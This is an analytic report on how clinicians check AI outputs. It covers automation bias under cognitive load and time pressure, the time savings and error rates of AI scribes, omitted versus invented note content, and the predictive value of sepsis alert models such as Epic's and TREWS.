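Clinicians usually have several other things to do when an AI output arrives. An AHRQ brief on cognitive load notes that overload can make people's decisions less flexible and lead them to rely on default thinking instead of conscious analysis. *Artificial intelligence, bias and clinical safety* reports that people are least likely to catch errors when the system has generally been reliable, they are doing several tasks at once, and they are at the end of a shift.

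Competing tasks can't fully explain why people skip checks. *Automation bias and verification complexity*, a systematic review by Lyell and Coiera (2017), found automation bias even among people doing a single task. The task was typically a diagnosis, and confirming the automated answer took a lot of work. Someone with nothing else to do may still skip a check if the evidence is scattered or hard to interpret.

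People also check less even when the evidence is easy to look up. In *Reduced Verification of Medication Alerts Increases Prescribing Errors* (2019), 120 Australian medical students near the end of their degrees used prescribing software to prescribe medicines for simulated patients. One medicine on each patient's list was dangerous for that patient. In some scenarios the software flagged it, in others it missed it and flagged a safe medicine instead, and in the rest it gave no alerts. The students could look up any medicine in a drug reference built into the software. The researchers had told them that alerts could be wrong and that they should trust the reference if the two disagreed.

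In scenarios where students opened the reference, they spent 34% of their time reading it when there were no alerts, 27% when the alerts were wrong and 18% when the alerts were correct. When the alerts were wrong, students who didn't look up the relevant medicine made more errors. But among students who opened the entry for a wrongly flagged medicine, 46% still refused to prescribe it, although the entry contradicted the alert, so in the model's terms these checks caught only slightly more than half of the errors.

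Students also checked each medicine less thoroughly when the list was longer. Reading the reference took up 34% of their time with three medicines and 20% with eight. At the median task times, both shares come to very roughly a minute, which had to cover more medicines in the longer list. But *Automation bias in electronic prescribing*, an earlier analysis of the same experiment, found that neither longer lists nor interruptions increased errors from automation bias.

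Another analysis of the experiment found that students who missed a dangerous medicine had a lower cognitive load than those who caught it. They probably weren't overwhelmed, and may have found the task easy because they had left the checking to the software. Overload could still matter more on a real ward, where mistakes have consequences and staff have more than eight prescriptions to handle.

### Output that looks finished

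Fluent text gives readers little reason to stop and check. *Black Box Warning*, a paper on LLMs in infectious-disease consultations, warns that users easily overlook details an LLM has invented, because people tend to do what takes the least effort. The problem is older than LLMs. The paper cites a study in which clinicians accepted a quarter of the automated heart-tracing reports that wrongly diagnosed atrial fibrillation, an irregular heart rhythm, and some patients received unnecessary drugs as a result.

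Clinicians who feel unsure have a reason to look something up, but AI advice can make them feel sure even when they are wrong. *Rethinking AI in clinical decision support* describes a study by Ong and colleagues in which clinicians worked on difficult eye cases with and without a conversational AI. They felt more confident and reported less mental effort with the AI, even when their answer went from right to wrong. Their confidence rose without justification in about a third of cases.

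Adding an explanation to the output can encourage or discourage checking. *Assessing the communication gap between AI models and healthcare professionals* found that explanations led users to think for longer when they disagreed with the model. It also cites evidence that explanations can make an output seem more rigorous than it is, so that users examine it less. Perhaps doctors test the explanation if they already doubt the output, and otherwise find it reassuring.

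### Errors too rare to keep people looking

As a tool improves, its users find fewer errors and so see less reason to check. In the invented example, a doctor finds an error in one of every 33 outputs checked from the less reliable tool, compared with one in 167 from the more reliable tool. A doctor who receives ten outputs each working day from the more reliable tool and checks one of them would find an error about once every eight months. The doctor might reasonably conclude that checking is a waste of time, and would have little warning if the tool got worse.

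Radiologists in one study rejected a tool's findings less often as they got used to it, but the hospital records don't show whether they had stopped checking. *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology* (Goldsmith-Pinkham, Tan and Zentefis, 2026) covers 117,063 scans read by 389 radiologists at an academic health system that was introducing software to detect pulmonary embolism, a blood clot in the lungs. The radiologists rejected 30% of the clots the software flagged in its first year and 12% by the second, after which the rate levelled off. Meanwhile, the average radiologist went from reading 5.3 of these scans a month to 10.4.

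Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues say the drop could reflect learning or automation bias. Radiologists may have discovered that many of their early rejections were mistakes, in which case accepting more flags was an improvement. Or they may have begun to defer to the software. Patients' death rates stayed roughly the same, but they are a poor test, since a patient treated for a clot that isn't there will usually survive. To find out which explanation is right, other radiologists would have to re-read a sample of the accepted scans without seeing the software's answer. The study also can't show that time pressure caused the drop, because ten scans a month are only a small part of a radiologist's workload.

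### Who benefits from a check

Most checks find nothing, and clinicians get little credit for them. Checking makes clinicians run late or finish work at home, while the benefit goes to a patient who may never hear about it. A check can therefore be worthwhile for the hospital and the patient but not for the clinician. AHRQ adds that clinicians may review AI outputs less carefully to get the lighter workload the tools were meant to bring.

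People may also put less effort into a task, or hand over responsibility for it, when an automated system does it too, according to *Understanding of Human Over-Reliance on Technology*, a PSQH article on medication safety.

Reminding people that they are responsible may do little to change this. *Check the box!* reports an experiment on choosing job applicants with an automated system's help. Participants warned about system errors averaged 22 clicks on one set of detailed pages, compared with 12 in the control group and 15 among those told that they were responsible for the decision. However, the warned group spent less time on another set of pages, each group had only about 30 people, and individuals varied widely. If the difference is real, it fits the model, because a warning about errors gives people more reason to expect that a check will find something, and a reminder about responsibility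 doesn't. *Automation bias in electronic prescribing* notes that efforts to reduce automation bias, including those aimed at checking, have had little success so far.

### Experiments on time pressure

In one small experiment, time pressure made clinicians rely more on AI, but it didn't make them switch from right answers to wrong ones more often. In *Automation Bias in AI-Assisted Medical Decision-Making under Time Pressure in Computational Pathology*, Rosbach, Ganz and colleagues (2024) asked 28 pathologists, residents and other pathology staff to estimate the percentage of cells in tissue images that were cancerous. This percentage matters because some genetic tests require a minimum, which is 25% for direct DNA sequencing. The participants judged 20 images without AI, then judged them again two weeks later with an AI's estimate on the screen. In each round, they had a ten-second countdown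 for half of the images.

The researchers measured reliance by how far participants moved from their first estimate towards the AI's, on a scale from 0 (ignored the AI) to 1 (adopted its estimate). For example, someone who first estimated 20%, saw an AI estimate of 40% and settled on 30% would score 0.5. The average score was 0.49 without the countdown and 0.55 with it.

Some participants started on the right side of the 25% threshold but moved to the wrong side after seeing a wrong AI estimate. This happened in 19 of 280 estimates (7%) with the countdown and in as many without it. The errors seemed larger under time pressure, averaging 28 percentage points instead of 19. But each average comes from only 19 estimates, so the difference could easily be due to chance.

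Rosbach and colleagues note that the 7% rate is in line with the 6% to 11% found in the earlier studies that Goddard, Roudsari and Wyatt reviewed in *Automation bias* (2011). The 7% is a share of all estimates, including those where the AI was right, so when the AI was wrong, it must have misled participants more than 7% of the time. But some of the switches would probably have happened anyway, because people's estimates vary from one day to the next, and no group repeated the task without AI to measure that variation.

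A later analysis of the same data, *Stuck on Suggestions* (Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues, 2026), found that the AI's estimate influenced the final answer almost as much as the participant's own first estimate did. The AI's influence was stronger with the countdown, and more experienced participants relied on it less. However, a countdown only roughly imitates pathologists' usual working conditions, because their time pressure normally comes from the number of specimens waiting rather than from a clock on each one.

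Experiments with lay participants show a larger effect. In *Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure* (Swaroop, Gajos and colleagues, 2023), 316 people worked through logic puzzles in which they chose medicines for sick aliens. The AI recommended the best medicine about 60% of the time, and otherwise a second-best or wrong one. When the recommendation appeared with the puzzle, participants followed second-best or wrong advice 41% of the time without timers and 59% with them. When they had to answer before seeing the advice, the figures were 36% and 44%.

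Relying on the AI was still a sensible response to the time pressure. With timers running, participants who saw the advice from the start scored 74%, while those who had no AI scored 51% in about the same time. Participants who saw the advice from the start accepted more bad advice but also benefited from the good advice, which was more common.

In an earlier experiment by Swaroop and colleagues, 159 people alternated between five-minute blocks with and without timers. The timers did not significantly increase over-reliance. One reason may be that people got used to working fast and kept doing so after the timers disappeared. If clinicians do the same, they might keep skipping checks in quieter periods, though habits formed over minutes in a game may not carry over to a clinic.

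Time pressure can improve performance when the automated advice is good. In *Automation Dependency Under Time Pressure*, people searching for targets in a simulated drone task depended more on an automated aid when they were hurried, which helped them when the aid was highly reliable. *Human-Automation Performance Under Time Pressure Has Limited Benefits* describes related research in which people with plenty of time tended to ignore a reliable aid and did worse than the aid would have done alone. They followed the aid when hurried, and did at least as well as it would have.

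### Willingness to question the tool

Some people seem to question advice more than others do, whatever the time pressure. In Swaroop and colleagues' experiments, people who often followed bad advice in the first half usually did so in the second half too. Only those who followed it less often did better than both the AI alone and people without AI. The participants were all new to the task, so differences in training can't explain this. But some were probably better at logic puzzles, so the experiments don't fully separate interest from ability.

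Personality questionnaires have not predicted very well who will check. The standard measure closest to interest is need for cognition, which is how much a person tends to enjoy demanding thinking. In Swaroop and colleagues' study, its link with over-reliance was weak enough to be due to chance. *Psychological Factors Influencing Appropriate Reliance on AI-enabled Clinical Decision Support Systems*, an experiment with dermatologists, also found that it had no significant effect on trust or reliance. However, the AI in that experiment gave only a classification with no explanation, so even a curious doctor had little to engage with.

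Clinicians' interest in checking AI results may depend as much on the department and the tool as on the individual. *To Engage or Not to Engage with AI for Critical Judgments* (Lebovitz, Lifshitz-Assaf and Levina, 2022) studied radiologists in three departments of a major US hospital, which used AI to diagnose lung cancer, diagnose breast cancer and assess bone age respectively. In all three, the AI's results often differed from the radiologists' first judgement without explanation, which made the radiologists less certain. Only those diagnosing lung cancer regularly questioned the results, tried to reconcile them with their own view and took them into account in their final diagnosis. The others either ignored the AI or accepted its results without much reflection.

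The lung cancer radiologists questioned the AI even though they were already overstretched and it took a lot of extra effort. A lack of time doesn't always stop clinicians from checking. But the departments used AI for different diagnoses, so we can't tell from the study whether the difference came from the radiologists, the tools or what was at stake.

### Do hurried clinicians reject advice instead?

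Cenacchi, Cao and Richards (2025) say in *SimClinician* that physicians under cognitive load are more likely to reject AI advice to preserve their autonomy. They cite earlier work for this claim. Their own experiment used simulated psychologists, so it provides no new evidence about real ones.

Clinicians sometimes give AI advice too little weight. Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026) found in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* that AI predictions did not improve radiologists' performance on average, partly because the radiologists underweighted them. But this could happen with or without time pressure, so it doesn't show that being rushed makes clinicians reject AI advice.

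People in a hurry seem more likely to reject AI advice when they have already reached their own answer. In *How Time Pressure in Different Phases of Decision-Making Influences Human-AI Collaboration*, Cao, Gómez Caballero and Huang (2023) studied people who received AI advice after making an initial decision. According to Swaroop and colleagues, giving them less time to reconsider usually made them rely on the advice less. Less time to look at the problem beforehand had no consistent effect.

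Repeated false alarms can also lead staff to reject alerts. *Deciding with the machine*, a commentary on nursing, describes a nurse who receives a third sepsis alert in one night for patients she has examined and considers stable. After dozens of false alerts in previous weeks, she dismisses it by reflex. In another scene, an inexperienced colleague delays reporting that a patient is getting worse because the system hasn't flagged anything. The scenes are illustrations rather than data, but they show how staff could ignore a system's alerts and still be reassured when it doesn't issue one.

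All of these results fit the idea that people who are short of time do whatever takes the least effort. Hurried clinicians would tend to accept a draft note, because signing it is easier than rewriting it, but dismiss an alert, because that is easier than going to examine the patient. Advice that arrives before a doctor has thought about a case can replace that thinking, while advice that arrives afterwards creates extra work. This idea draws on very different experiments, many with people who weren't clinicians, so it still needs a direct test on a ward.

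Both high and low agreement with a tool may be signs that nobody is checking. In their study of lung clots, Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues measured radiologists' engagement with the software by how often they moved the cursor over its alerts. Radiologists who did this for about 8% of alerts and those who did it for about 45% both agreed with 81% of the clots the software flagged. The researchers suggest that the less engaged radiologists were bypassing the software while the more engaged ones were examining its findings.

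## Does reviewing AI-written notes and messages use up the time they save?

Clinicians who skip checks finish sooner, so a tool can appear to save time partly because people don't check its output. This is a particular problem when measuring the benefits of AI scribes, which replace writing with reading. They save time only if reading and correcting a draft takes less time than writing the note:

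net time saved = time to write unaided − time to review − time to correct

In the table's invented example, a doctor normally takes five minutes to write a note. On a quick read, the doctor looks over the draft and fixes an obvious mistake. On a careful read, the doctor checks it line by line, replays the doubtful parts of the recording and finds more to correct.

| Minutes per note | Quick read | Careful read |
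|---|---|---|
| Writing the note unaided | 5 | 5 |
| Reading the draft | 0.5 | 1.5 |
| Replaying parts of the recording | 0 | 2 |
| Correcting the draft | 0.5 | 1.5 |
| Net time saved | 4 | 0 |

Over 16 visits, a clinician who reads the AI scribe's notes quickly saves more than an hour, while one who reads them carefully saves no time. The careful reader might still prefer to use the scribe, perhaps because it lets them look at the patient instead of typing. But a hospital that measured only time saved would conclude that quick readers use the tool better.

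### How much time scribes save

A randomized trial found a modest time saving with one AI scribe and no clear saving with another. Lukac and colleagues (2025), in *Ambient AI Scribes in Clinical Practice*, assigned 238 outpatient physicians in 14 specialties to Microsoft's DAX Copilot, a rival product called Nabla, or their usual way of writing notes. The trial covered about 72,000 visits, according to Medical Economics (2026). Nabla reduced the time physicians spent in notes by 9.5%. DAX reduced it by 1.7%, which could easily be due to chance.

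Physicians used the scribes in only about a third of visits, so these averages understate the time saved when a scribe was used. If Nabla's whole saving came from those visits, it cut the time for each of those notes by nearly 30%. But physicians probably switched the scribe on when they expected it to help, so using it in every visit might not save as much per note. The trial was also short and took place at a single academic centre, according to UCLA Health's *UCLA study finds AI scribes may reduce documentation time*.

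*Changes in Clinician Time Expenditure and Visit Quantity* (Rotenstein, Holmgren and colleagues, April 2026), a larger but non-randomized study, compared 1,809 clinicians who received access to an AI scribe with 6,772 who did not, across five American academic health systems. For every eight hours of scheduled appointments, access reduced documentation time by an estimated 16.0 minutes (about 10%) and total time in the electronic record by 13.4 minutes (about 3%). TechTarget contrasts these results with claims that scribes save doctors about an hour a day.

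Clinicians who used a scribe in at least half of their visits saved more time, with 27.3 fewer minutes of documentation and 21.3 fewer minutes in the record overall. Only about a third of those with access used it that often. The scribe may suit them best, so a hospital that pushed everyone else to use it as much might not get the same result. Rotenstein and colleagues compared how each group's time changed, which removes the effect of fixed differences between clinicians. However, those who chose a scribe may have been about to change how they worked anyway.

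Review doesn't seem to use up all the time saved, at least at the amount of review clinicians currently do. Documentation time should already include most of the time they spend reading and editing drafts, because they do that work in the note. But the saving is small enough that more careful checking could remove it. If appointments last half an hour, eight hours hold 16 visits, so the average saving is one minute per visit, and the frequent users' saving is about 1 minute 40 seconds. Replaying two minutes of each recording would take longer than the time either group saved.

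Clinicians with access to a scribe used some of the saved time to see more patients, about half an extra visit a week. They averaged about 27 visits a week. If appointments lasted half an hour, they would have saved roughly 27 minutes of documentation a week and spent 15 of them on the extra half visit. Work outside scheduled hours fell by 3.1 minutes per eight scheduled hours, but this could be due to chance.

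Neither study shows how carefully clinicians read the drafts. Software logs record how long a note was open, but not whether the doctor spent that time checking the medicines against the recording or answering a nurse's question. Lukac and colleagues surveyed physicians about errors but did not audit their notes. Rotenstein and colleagues suggest that clinicians may have spent some of the saved time reviewing documentation for accuracy, but did not track how clinicians used that time. To measure careful reading, researchers would have to plant known errors in drafts and count how many remained in the signed notes.

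### Burnout and attention to the patient

Scribes seem to relieve clinicians more than the time saved would suggest. HealthDay (2025) reports that Lukac and colleagues also surveyed physicians about burnout and their work environment, and that the scribes may have improved physicians' well-being. Afshar and colleagues ran a second randomized trial with 66 clinicians, according to UW Health's *New research shows ambient AI measurably improves health care practitioner well-being*. Consultant360 reports that the scribe reduced exhaustion and feelings of disengagement from other people but did not significantly increase professional fulfilment.

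These are clinicians' own ratings, and everyone in the trials knew whether they had a scribe, so people who had looked forward to getting one might report feeling better for that reason alone. Still, the time saving is modest, which suggests that something else contributes to the better ratings. Rebecca Mishuris, the senior author of the five-system study, says in Mass General Brigham's *AI Scribes Linked to Modest Reductions in Electronic Health Record Use* that the time saved is unlikely to explain the reductions in burnout that earlier studies found.

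Clinicians may feel better because they no longer have to remember every detail until they can write it down. If so, careful review could bring back some of the strain, even if it took little time, because they would again have to remember what the patient said. The trials can't test this explanation because they did not vary how carefully clinicians reviewed their notes.

Attention to the patient is harder to measure than time or burnout. One of the main reasons for using a scribe is that a doctor who isn't typing can look at the patient, but logs of computer use don't show where the doctor was looking or whether the patient felt heard. CHAI's *Testing and Evaluation (T&E) Framework*, from a coalition that develops guidance on health AI, recommends measuring attention to the patient with patient and clinician surveys, observation and interviews. Interview studies such as *Physician Perspectives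 on Ambient AI Scribes* (2025) can record what doctors noticed, but not how attention changed from the patient's side. UCLA Health lists patients' experience of care among the outcomes that longer studies still need to measure.

An AI scribe could also give doctors new things to attend to. It records only what is said aloud, so a doctor who wants examination findings in the note has to speak them. This might help the patient follow the examination, or it might make the visit feel like dictation.

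### How many drafts contain errors

Published error rates vary so much that a rate means little unless the reader knows how it was measured. *One note in three* (Fox, Markham and colleagues, 2026) shows how much the method can affect the rate. The researchers ran 142 consultations through three commercial scribes, which produced 565 notes. Most of the consultations were either British primary care recordings, in which real doctors saw actors playing patients, or American clinic visits. The researchers wrote the other 40 themselves.

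An LLM searched every note for possible errors and flagged 5,898 as important. Two other LLMs then compared each one with the transcript, with instructions to reject it if they reasonably could, and a third settled disagreements. They upheld 618. Many of these were repeats, and Fox and colleagues estimate that there were about 265 distinct errors. At least one error appeared in 177 notes (31.3%).

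A physician on the research team then reviewed a sample of the results and agreed with 20 of 21 upheld findings. An independent clinician agreed with all 12 in a different sample. But the two also judged all 13 rejected findings they saw to be errors. The LLMs may have been too strict, or clinicians may tend to agree with any reported error.

In a sample of 115 draft notes, the strict method, which counted only errors that were hard to dispute, found an error in 27.8%. When the researchers asked one of the same models to count anything a reasonable reviewer would want corrected, however minor, it found an error in 96.5%.

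Some of the errors in the strict count might not occur in a hospital, because the scribes had no access to a patient record, which could have supplied the names, sexes and dates they made up. Excluding all errors of these kinds lowers the rate to 24.8%.

Many of the other errors could matter to patients. In one consultation about chest pain, the patient's answer to the allergy question was inaudible, and the scribe recorded an aspirin allergy. A later doctor might then withhold aspirin from someone having a heart attack. Two of the products described physical examinations in notes on telephone calls. In another note, a scribe recorded a heart tracing as done although the patient still had to book it.

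Ontario's tests of 20 scribes also found many errors, but they counted faulty systems rather than faulty notes. Supply Ontario, the province's purchasing agency, and its partners ran the tests before recommending the scribes to doctors in 2024, according to Canadian Healthcare Technology (2026). The province's Auditor General later examined the results. Canadian HR Reporter's *AI systems for Ontario doctors hallucinate* lists three main problems:

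- nine systems invented clinical information, such as referrals and test orders
- 12 recorded a different drug from the one the doctor had prescribed
- 17 missed key details about mental health in at least one test, and six missed such details in both.

Each system was tested on two simulated conversations, according to Ars Technica's *Your doctor's AI notetaker may be making things up, Ontario audit finds* (2026). If each of the 20 systems produced one note per conversation, there were 40 notes. Eleven systems missed mental-health details in one note and six missed them in both, so 23 of the 40 notes (58%) had this error. Between 12 and 24 notes listed wrong drugs; the exact number is unclear because the published counts don't show how many systems made the mistake twice. These tests are weak evidence about current products because they covered only two conversations and the software is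 now more than two years old.

*Use of Artificial Intelligence in the Ontario Government* (Office of the Auditor General of Ontario, 2026) recommends that scribe software require users to confirm that they have reviewed each note. Supply Ontario agreed to explore whether this is feasible. Users could still confirm a note without reviewing it.

Reddy and colleagues, writing in *Annals of Internal Medicine*, compared notes by 11 AI scribes and 18 human note-takers on overall quality rather than number of errors. According to UW Medicine, both groups worked from audio recordings of five standardized primary care visits, and the humans included physicians, pharmacists and nurses. Thirty raters scored the notes on a 50-point scale without knowing who had written them. HealthDay reports that the human notes scored higher in all five cases, with the largest gap in a case of back pain (43.8 against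 20.3).

That recording had background noise, according to epocrates. NEJM Clinician adds that two other visits included accented speech, and that in one the doctor and patient wore masks. Real clinics have these conditions too, so a test without them would make the scribes look better than they are. Epocrates also reports that the AI notes fell furthest behind in thoroughness, organization and usefulness.

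Reddy and colleagues' comparison favoured the human notes in two ways. They compared unreviewed AI drafts with finished human notes, but in practice a clinician can correct the draft before signing it. The humans could also write from a recording, whereas a doctor in clinic normally writes from memory, often in a hurry.

The rating scale is another weakness. Fox and colleagues describe an earlier study in which two ratings of the same emergency department notes on this scale were almost uncorrelated. Averaging several raters reduces this inconsistency, and a 23-point gap is too large to dismiss as noise, but smaller differences are weak evidence.

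### Omissions and inventions

An AI scribe can omit something that was said or add something that wasn't. An omission here is a fact missing from the note, not a clinician's failure to act because no prompt appeared. Studies disagree about whether omissions or additions are more common. The table includes three studies that Fox et al. summarize, by Biro et al., Kernberg et al. and Asgari et al.

| Study | What the figures count | Omissions | Inventions |
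|---|---|---|---|
| Fox and colleagues, three scribes | Share of upheld findings | 23.1% | 29.3% |
| Biro and colleagues, one scribe | Share of errors | 83% | 4% |
| Biro and colleagues, another scribe | Share of errors | 54% | 11% |
| Kernberg and colleagues, ChatGPT-4 | Share of errors | 86.3% | 10.5% |
| Asgari and colleagues, LLM-written notes | Share of sentences | 3.45% of the transcript | 1.47% of the note |
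| Ontario's tests | Systems with at least one | 17 of 20 (mental health only) | 9 of 20 |

The rows don't all measure the same thing, so Asgari and colleagues' 1.47% of sentences shouldn't be compared with Fox and colleagues' 29.3% of findings. Most of the remaining findings in Fox and colleagues' study were wrong details rather than omissions or inventions. For example, one scribe recorded half the paracetamol dose the doctor had prescribed.

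Omissions are probably more common than fabrications, even though Fox and colleagues report a lower figure for them. Their strict method upheld 24.6% of suspected fabrications but only 6.1% of suspected omissions. It is easy to check that an allergy in the note never came up in the consultation, but deciding that a missing fact should have been included takes judgement, which gave the LLMs more grounds to reject suspected omissions. In a sample of 40 rejected omissions, a quarter were rejected because the fact appeared elsewhere in the note, though perhaps not where a reader would look for it.

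The studies' results are closer when they count the same thing. Fox and colleagues found an omission in 15.4% of notes. They also describe a study by Taylor and colleagues in which physicians evaluated 356 of their own AI-drafted notes and found an accidental omission in 18%. The 18% is probably too low, because physicians can't report that a fact is missing if they have forgotten it.

Some omissions happen because nobody said the fact aloud. Fox and colleagues cite a study that simulated taking medication histories, in which adding video removed almost all the omissions that occurred with audio alone. Presumably the camera captured details that nobody read out.

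### Why omissions are harder to catch

When a draft omits something, such as a warning, the reader has nothing on the page to question and has to work out what the note should contain, then check whether it is there. In the invented case of the woman with a cough, the draft's "no blood in sputum" at least shows her doctor a statement about blood to question. If the draft had also left out her remark about losing weight, the doctor would have to remember it without a prompt.

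People generally find it easier to recognize something than to recall it unprompted. A draft can also seem complete because every heading has text under it. In Fox and colleagues' study, one note gave advice for gastroenteritis but left out the diagnosis. A doctor who remembered making the diagnosis might not notice it was missing.

LLMs also have trouble detecting omissions. Fox and colleagues describe a companion study in which LLMs compared notes with transcripts. The LLMs scored 0.79 to 0.94 at telling notes with added or altered content from clean ones, on a measure where guessing scores 0.5. For notes with a missing fact, they scored only 0.50 to 0.63.

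The LLMs did better when they first listed the facts in the transcript and then checked the note for each one. Even so, the more sensitive version of this method caught only 36.9% of the notes with an omission and wrongly flagged 6.2% of clean notes. A doctor could similarly jot down the two or three most important facts before opening the draft, though the study didn't test this with people.

Linking each sentence of a note to the recording would help doctors catch invented details much more than omissions, because a missing fact has no sentence to click on. To find an omission, the doctor would have to listen to the conversation again or read the transcript, which could take longer than writing the note.

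Delay makes both kinds of error harder to catch, because the doctor's memory of the visit fades. By evening, the doctor may confuse the visit with several others about coughs, and "no blood in sputum" will sound plausible because most of those patients had none. Delay probably affects omissions more, since the doctor has to recall the missing fact without a prompt. None of the scribe studies here measured the effect of delay.

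Some notes stay open much longer than an evening. A Massachusetts study described in I.M. Matters (2025) tracked the share of notes still open after two business days. A doctor who sees 16 patients a day could see about 30 other patients in that time.

The same programme paid virtual scribes to review and finalize the AI's drafts. This shifts some of the reading from the doctor to the scribe, so a hospital should count the scribe's time too when it works out how much time the AI saves. A reviewer who was not in the room has no memory of the visit, but with the recording and enough time, they might check the draft more thoroughly than a tired doctor would.

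### Drafted replies to patients

The scribe trials did not test AI-drafted replies to patients' messages. Their time savings probably don't apply to those replies, because writing is a smaller part of answering a message than of producing a note.

In an invented example, a patient writes that her ankles have swollen since she started a new blood pressure tablet. Her doctor takes 30 seconds to read the message, a minute to look at her record and 90 seconds to type an answer. An AI draft can replace only the typing, so if reading and editing it takes a minute, the doctor saves 30 seconds. To save much more, the doctor would have to skip checking the record.

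The draft explains that some blood pressure tablets cause swollen ankles and suggests that the patient raise her legs. This is reasonable general advice, but it leaves out a question about shortness of breath, which together with swelling can be a sign of heart failure. A doctor who thinks about the patient's message before reading the draft would probably ask about this, while one who starts with the draft may only consider whether its advice is correct.

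A reply to a patient's message is easier to check than a visit note in one respect. The patient's words stay on the screen, so the doctor doesn't have to remember them, and waiting until evening makes the check less prone to error than it would for a note. But an error can affect the patient sooner, because she may act on the reply within minutes. Although she can write back if something seems wrong, she is unlikely to notice that the reply should have asked about breathlessness.

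To measure the net saving, researchers would have to time doctors reading the patient's message and record as well as working on the reply. If they timed only the typing, they could count it as a benefit of the tool when doctors skipped reading the record.

### Are scribes worth using despite their errors?

Doctors' own notes contain errors too, so a hospital needs to compare reviewed AI drafts with the notes its doctors would otherwise have written. The closest figures come from a scribe vendor. Fox and colleagues report that Palm and colleagues found invented content (hallucinations) in 31% of AI notes and 20% of physician-written notes for the same visits. They caution that the 20% figure may reflect how strict the rating was as much as how good the notes were.

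If these figures are taken at face value and the AI notes were unedited drafts, clinicians would have to fix about 35% of the faulty ones to lower the rate from 31% to 20%. If a check finds 60% of errors, as assumed earlier, they would have to check nearly six drafts in ten. That seems achievable, but it is far more than the one in ten that clinicians checked in the earlier example of a reliable tool. The comparison also covers only inventions. Fox and colleagues had no clinician-written notes to compare with theirs, so we can't tell from their study whether scribes leave out more than doctors do.

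Other evidence in favour of scribes is weaker than it looks. UCSF reports that physicians who adopted scribes billed for 5.8% more work, with no rise in denied insurance claims, and concludes that documentation quality did not suffer. But insurers decide whether a claim qualifies for payment, and they cannot know that a patient mentioned an allergy that the note leaves out. The quality scores in Afshar and colleagues' trial are more relevant. Notes scored between 3.97 and 4.99 out of 5 on different aspects of quality, but high averages can hide an occasional dangerous error.

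The case for scribes is strongest when the clinician checks the draft promptly and knows where errors are likely. Fox and colleagues advise clinicians to concentrate on a few parts of the note:

- allergies, medicines and doses
- examinations that may not have taken place
- the patient's name and sex, if the record doesn't supply them
- the diagnosis the clinician gave the patient
- plans that the note records as already done.

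If this took an extra 40 seconds per note, it would add about 11 minutes over 16 visits. Frequent users saved 27 minutes of documentation, so the doctor would keep more than half of the saving while checking the parts where most of the serious errors occurred. But a quick targeted check would still miss many omissions, such as the patient's remark about losing weight.

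## What do alerts, waiting and extra steps do to clinical work?

Doctors can read a draft note when they have time, but an alert interrupts another task, often with a pop-up that blocks the screen until the clinician responds. Pop-ups are the most common form of alert in real-world use, according to *Strategies for Embedding Prediction Models in Clinical Decision‑Making Workflows*, a 2026 review. AI tools also disrupt work when clinicians have to wait for an output or take extra steps, such as typing a reason for disagreeing. All of this takes time whether or not the AI is right, and that time has to come from checking the AI's output, from other tasks or from patients.

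### Why a fairly accurate model interrupts mostly for nothing

In an invented example, a hospital runs a sepsis model on 1,000 patients, 20 of whom are developing sepsis. The model flags 80% of those 20 (its sensitivity) and leaves 90% of the other 980 unflagged (its specificity).

| | Patients | Alerts |
|---|---|---|
| Developing sepsis | 20 | 16 |
| Not developing sepsis | 980 | 98 |
| Total | 1,000 | 114 |

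The model classifies about 90% of patients correctly, yet 98 of its 114 alerts are false. Its positive predictive value, the share of alerts that are correct, is 16 ÷ 114, or 14%. Patients without sepsis outnumber those with it by 49 to 1, so false alerts outnumber true ones even though the model detects most sepsis cases and wrongly flags only a small share of the other patients.

Perfect sensitivity would barely change this, since only 20 of 118 alerts (17%) would be correct. Raising the specificity to 98% would help much more, because it would cut the false alerts to about 20 and raise the positive predictive value to 45%. Using the model on a ward where sepsis is more common would also help. If 200 of the 1,000 patients were ill, the original model would produce 160 true alerts and 80 false ones, so two-thirds would be correct.

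If a nurse needs five minutes at the bedside to check each alert, 114 alerts take nine and a half hours, or about 36 minutes for each case found. A hospital might gladly spend that time on a disease as dangerous as sepsis, but the checks interrupt nurses for five minutes each, and six out of seven checks find no case.

### The Epic model and TREWS

The first version of the Epic Sepsis Model missed two-thirds of sepsis cases in an independent test at the University of Michigan's hospital. The test covered 38,455 stays, 2,552 of them with sepsis, and the model raised alerts in 18% of all stays (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021, *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*). Only 12% of the patients it flagged had sepsis, according to the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*. Staff would have had to examine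 eight patients to find one case, even if they ignored every alert after a patient's first.

A correct alert may also give clinicians no new information. The published counts imply that the model flagged 843 stays with sepsis, but the patient had gone without prompt antibiotics in only 183 of them. That is about one in 38 of all the stays the model flagged, with or without sepsis.

Johns Hopkins developed a rival, the Targeted Real-time Early Warning System (TREWS), which did better in use. *Human–machine teaming is key to AI adoption* reports that, at five hospitals over two years, TREWS raised 31,591 alerts across 469,419 patient encounters, or about one for every 15. It flagged 82% of sepsis cases. Staff recorded an evaluation for 89% of the alerts and confirmed sepsis in 38% of those. Based on clinicians' feedback, the developers delayed alerts at one hospital until patients showed a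 sign of organ dysfunction. This probably made the alerts more credible but reduced their lead time.

The 38% isn't directly comparable with Epic's 12%. Clinicians confirmed the TREWS alerts after seeing them, and may sometimes have agreed because of them, whereas Wong, Otles and colleagues applied fixed criteria to the records. Still, staff answered nine in ten TREWS alerts, so they had not stopped paying attention to them.

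In *Prospective, multi-site study of patient outcomes*, Adams and colleagues (2022) followed 6,877 patients with sepsis whom TREWS had flagged before they started antibiotics. After adjustment, in-hospital mortality was 3.3 percentage points lower among patients whose alert a clinician confirmed within three hours than among the rest.

Mirugwe (2026), in *When the algorithm passes the test but fails the patient*, calls this study a trial, but nobody assigned patients to a quick or slow response. Clinicians may confirm an alert sooner when the diagnosis is obvious, or when the ward has enough staff, and either could affect survival. Mirugwe also credits much of TREWS's success to the nurses and doctors who helped design it, but acknowledges that the two systems differ in their data, targets and institutional support. That explanation is plausible, but comparing two products can't separate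 the effect of clinicians' involvement from the effects of those other differences.

### Has the newer Epic model fixed the problem?

Epic's second version, released in 2022, is better than the first. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested both versions on 227,091 encounters at four US health systems. They set the alert threshold at each system so that the model would flag 60% of sepsis cases. With the new version, 13% to 26% of flagged patients had sepsis, compared with 7% to 14% with the old one.

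The thresholds needed to reach 60% ranged from 14 to 37 on the model's 100-point scale. A hospital that copied another's setting could therefore get far more alerts, or miss far more cases, than it expected.

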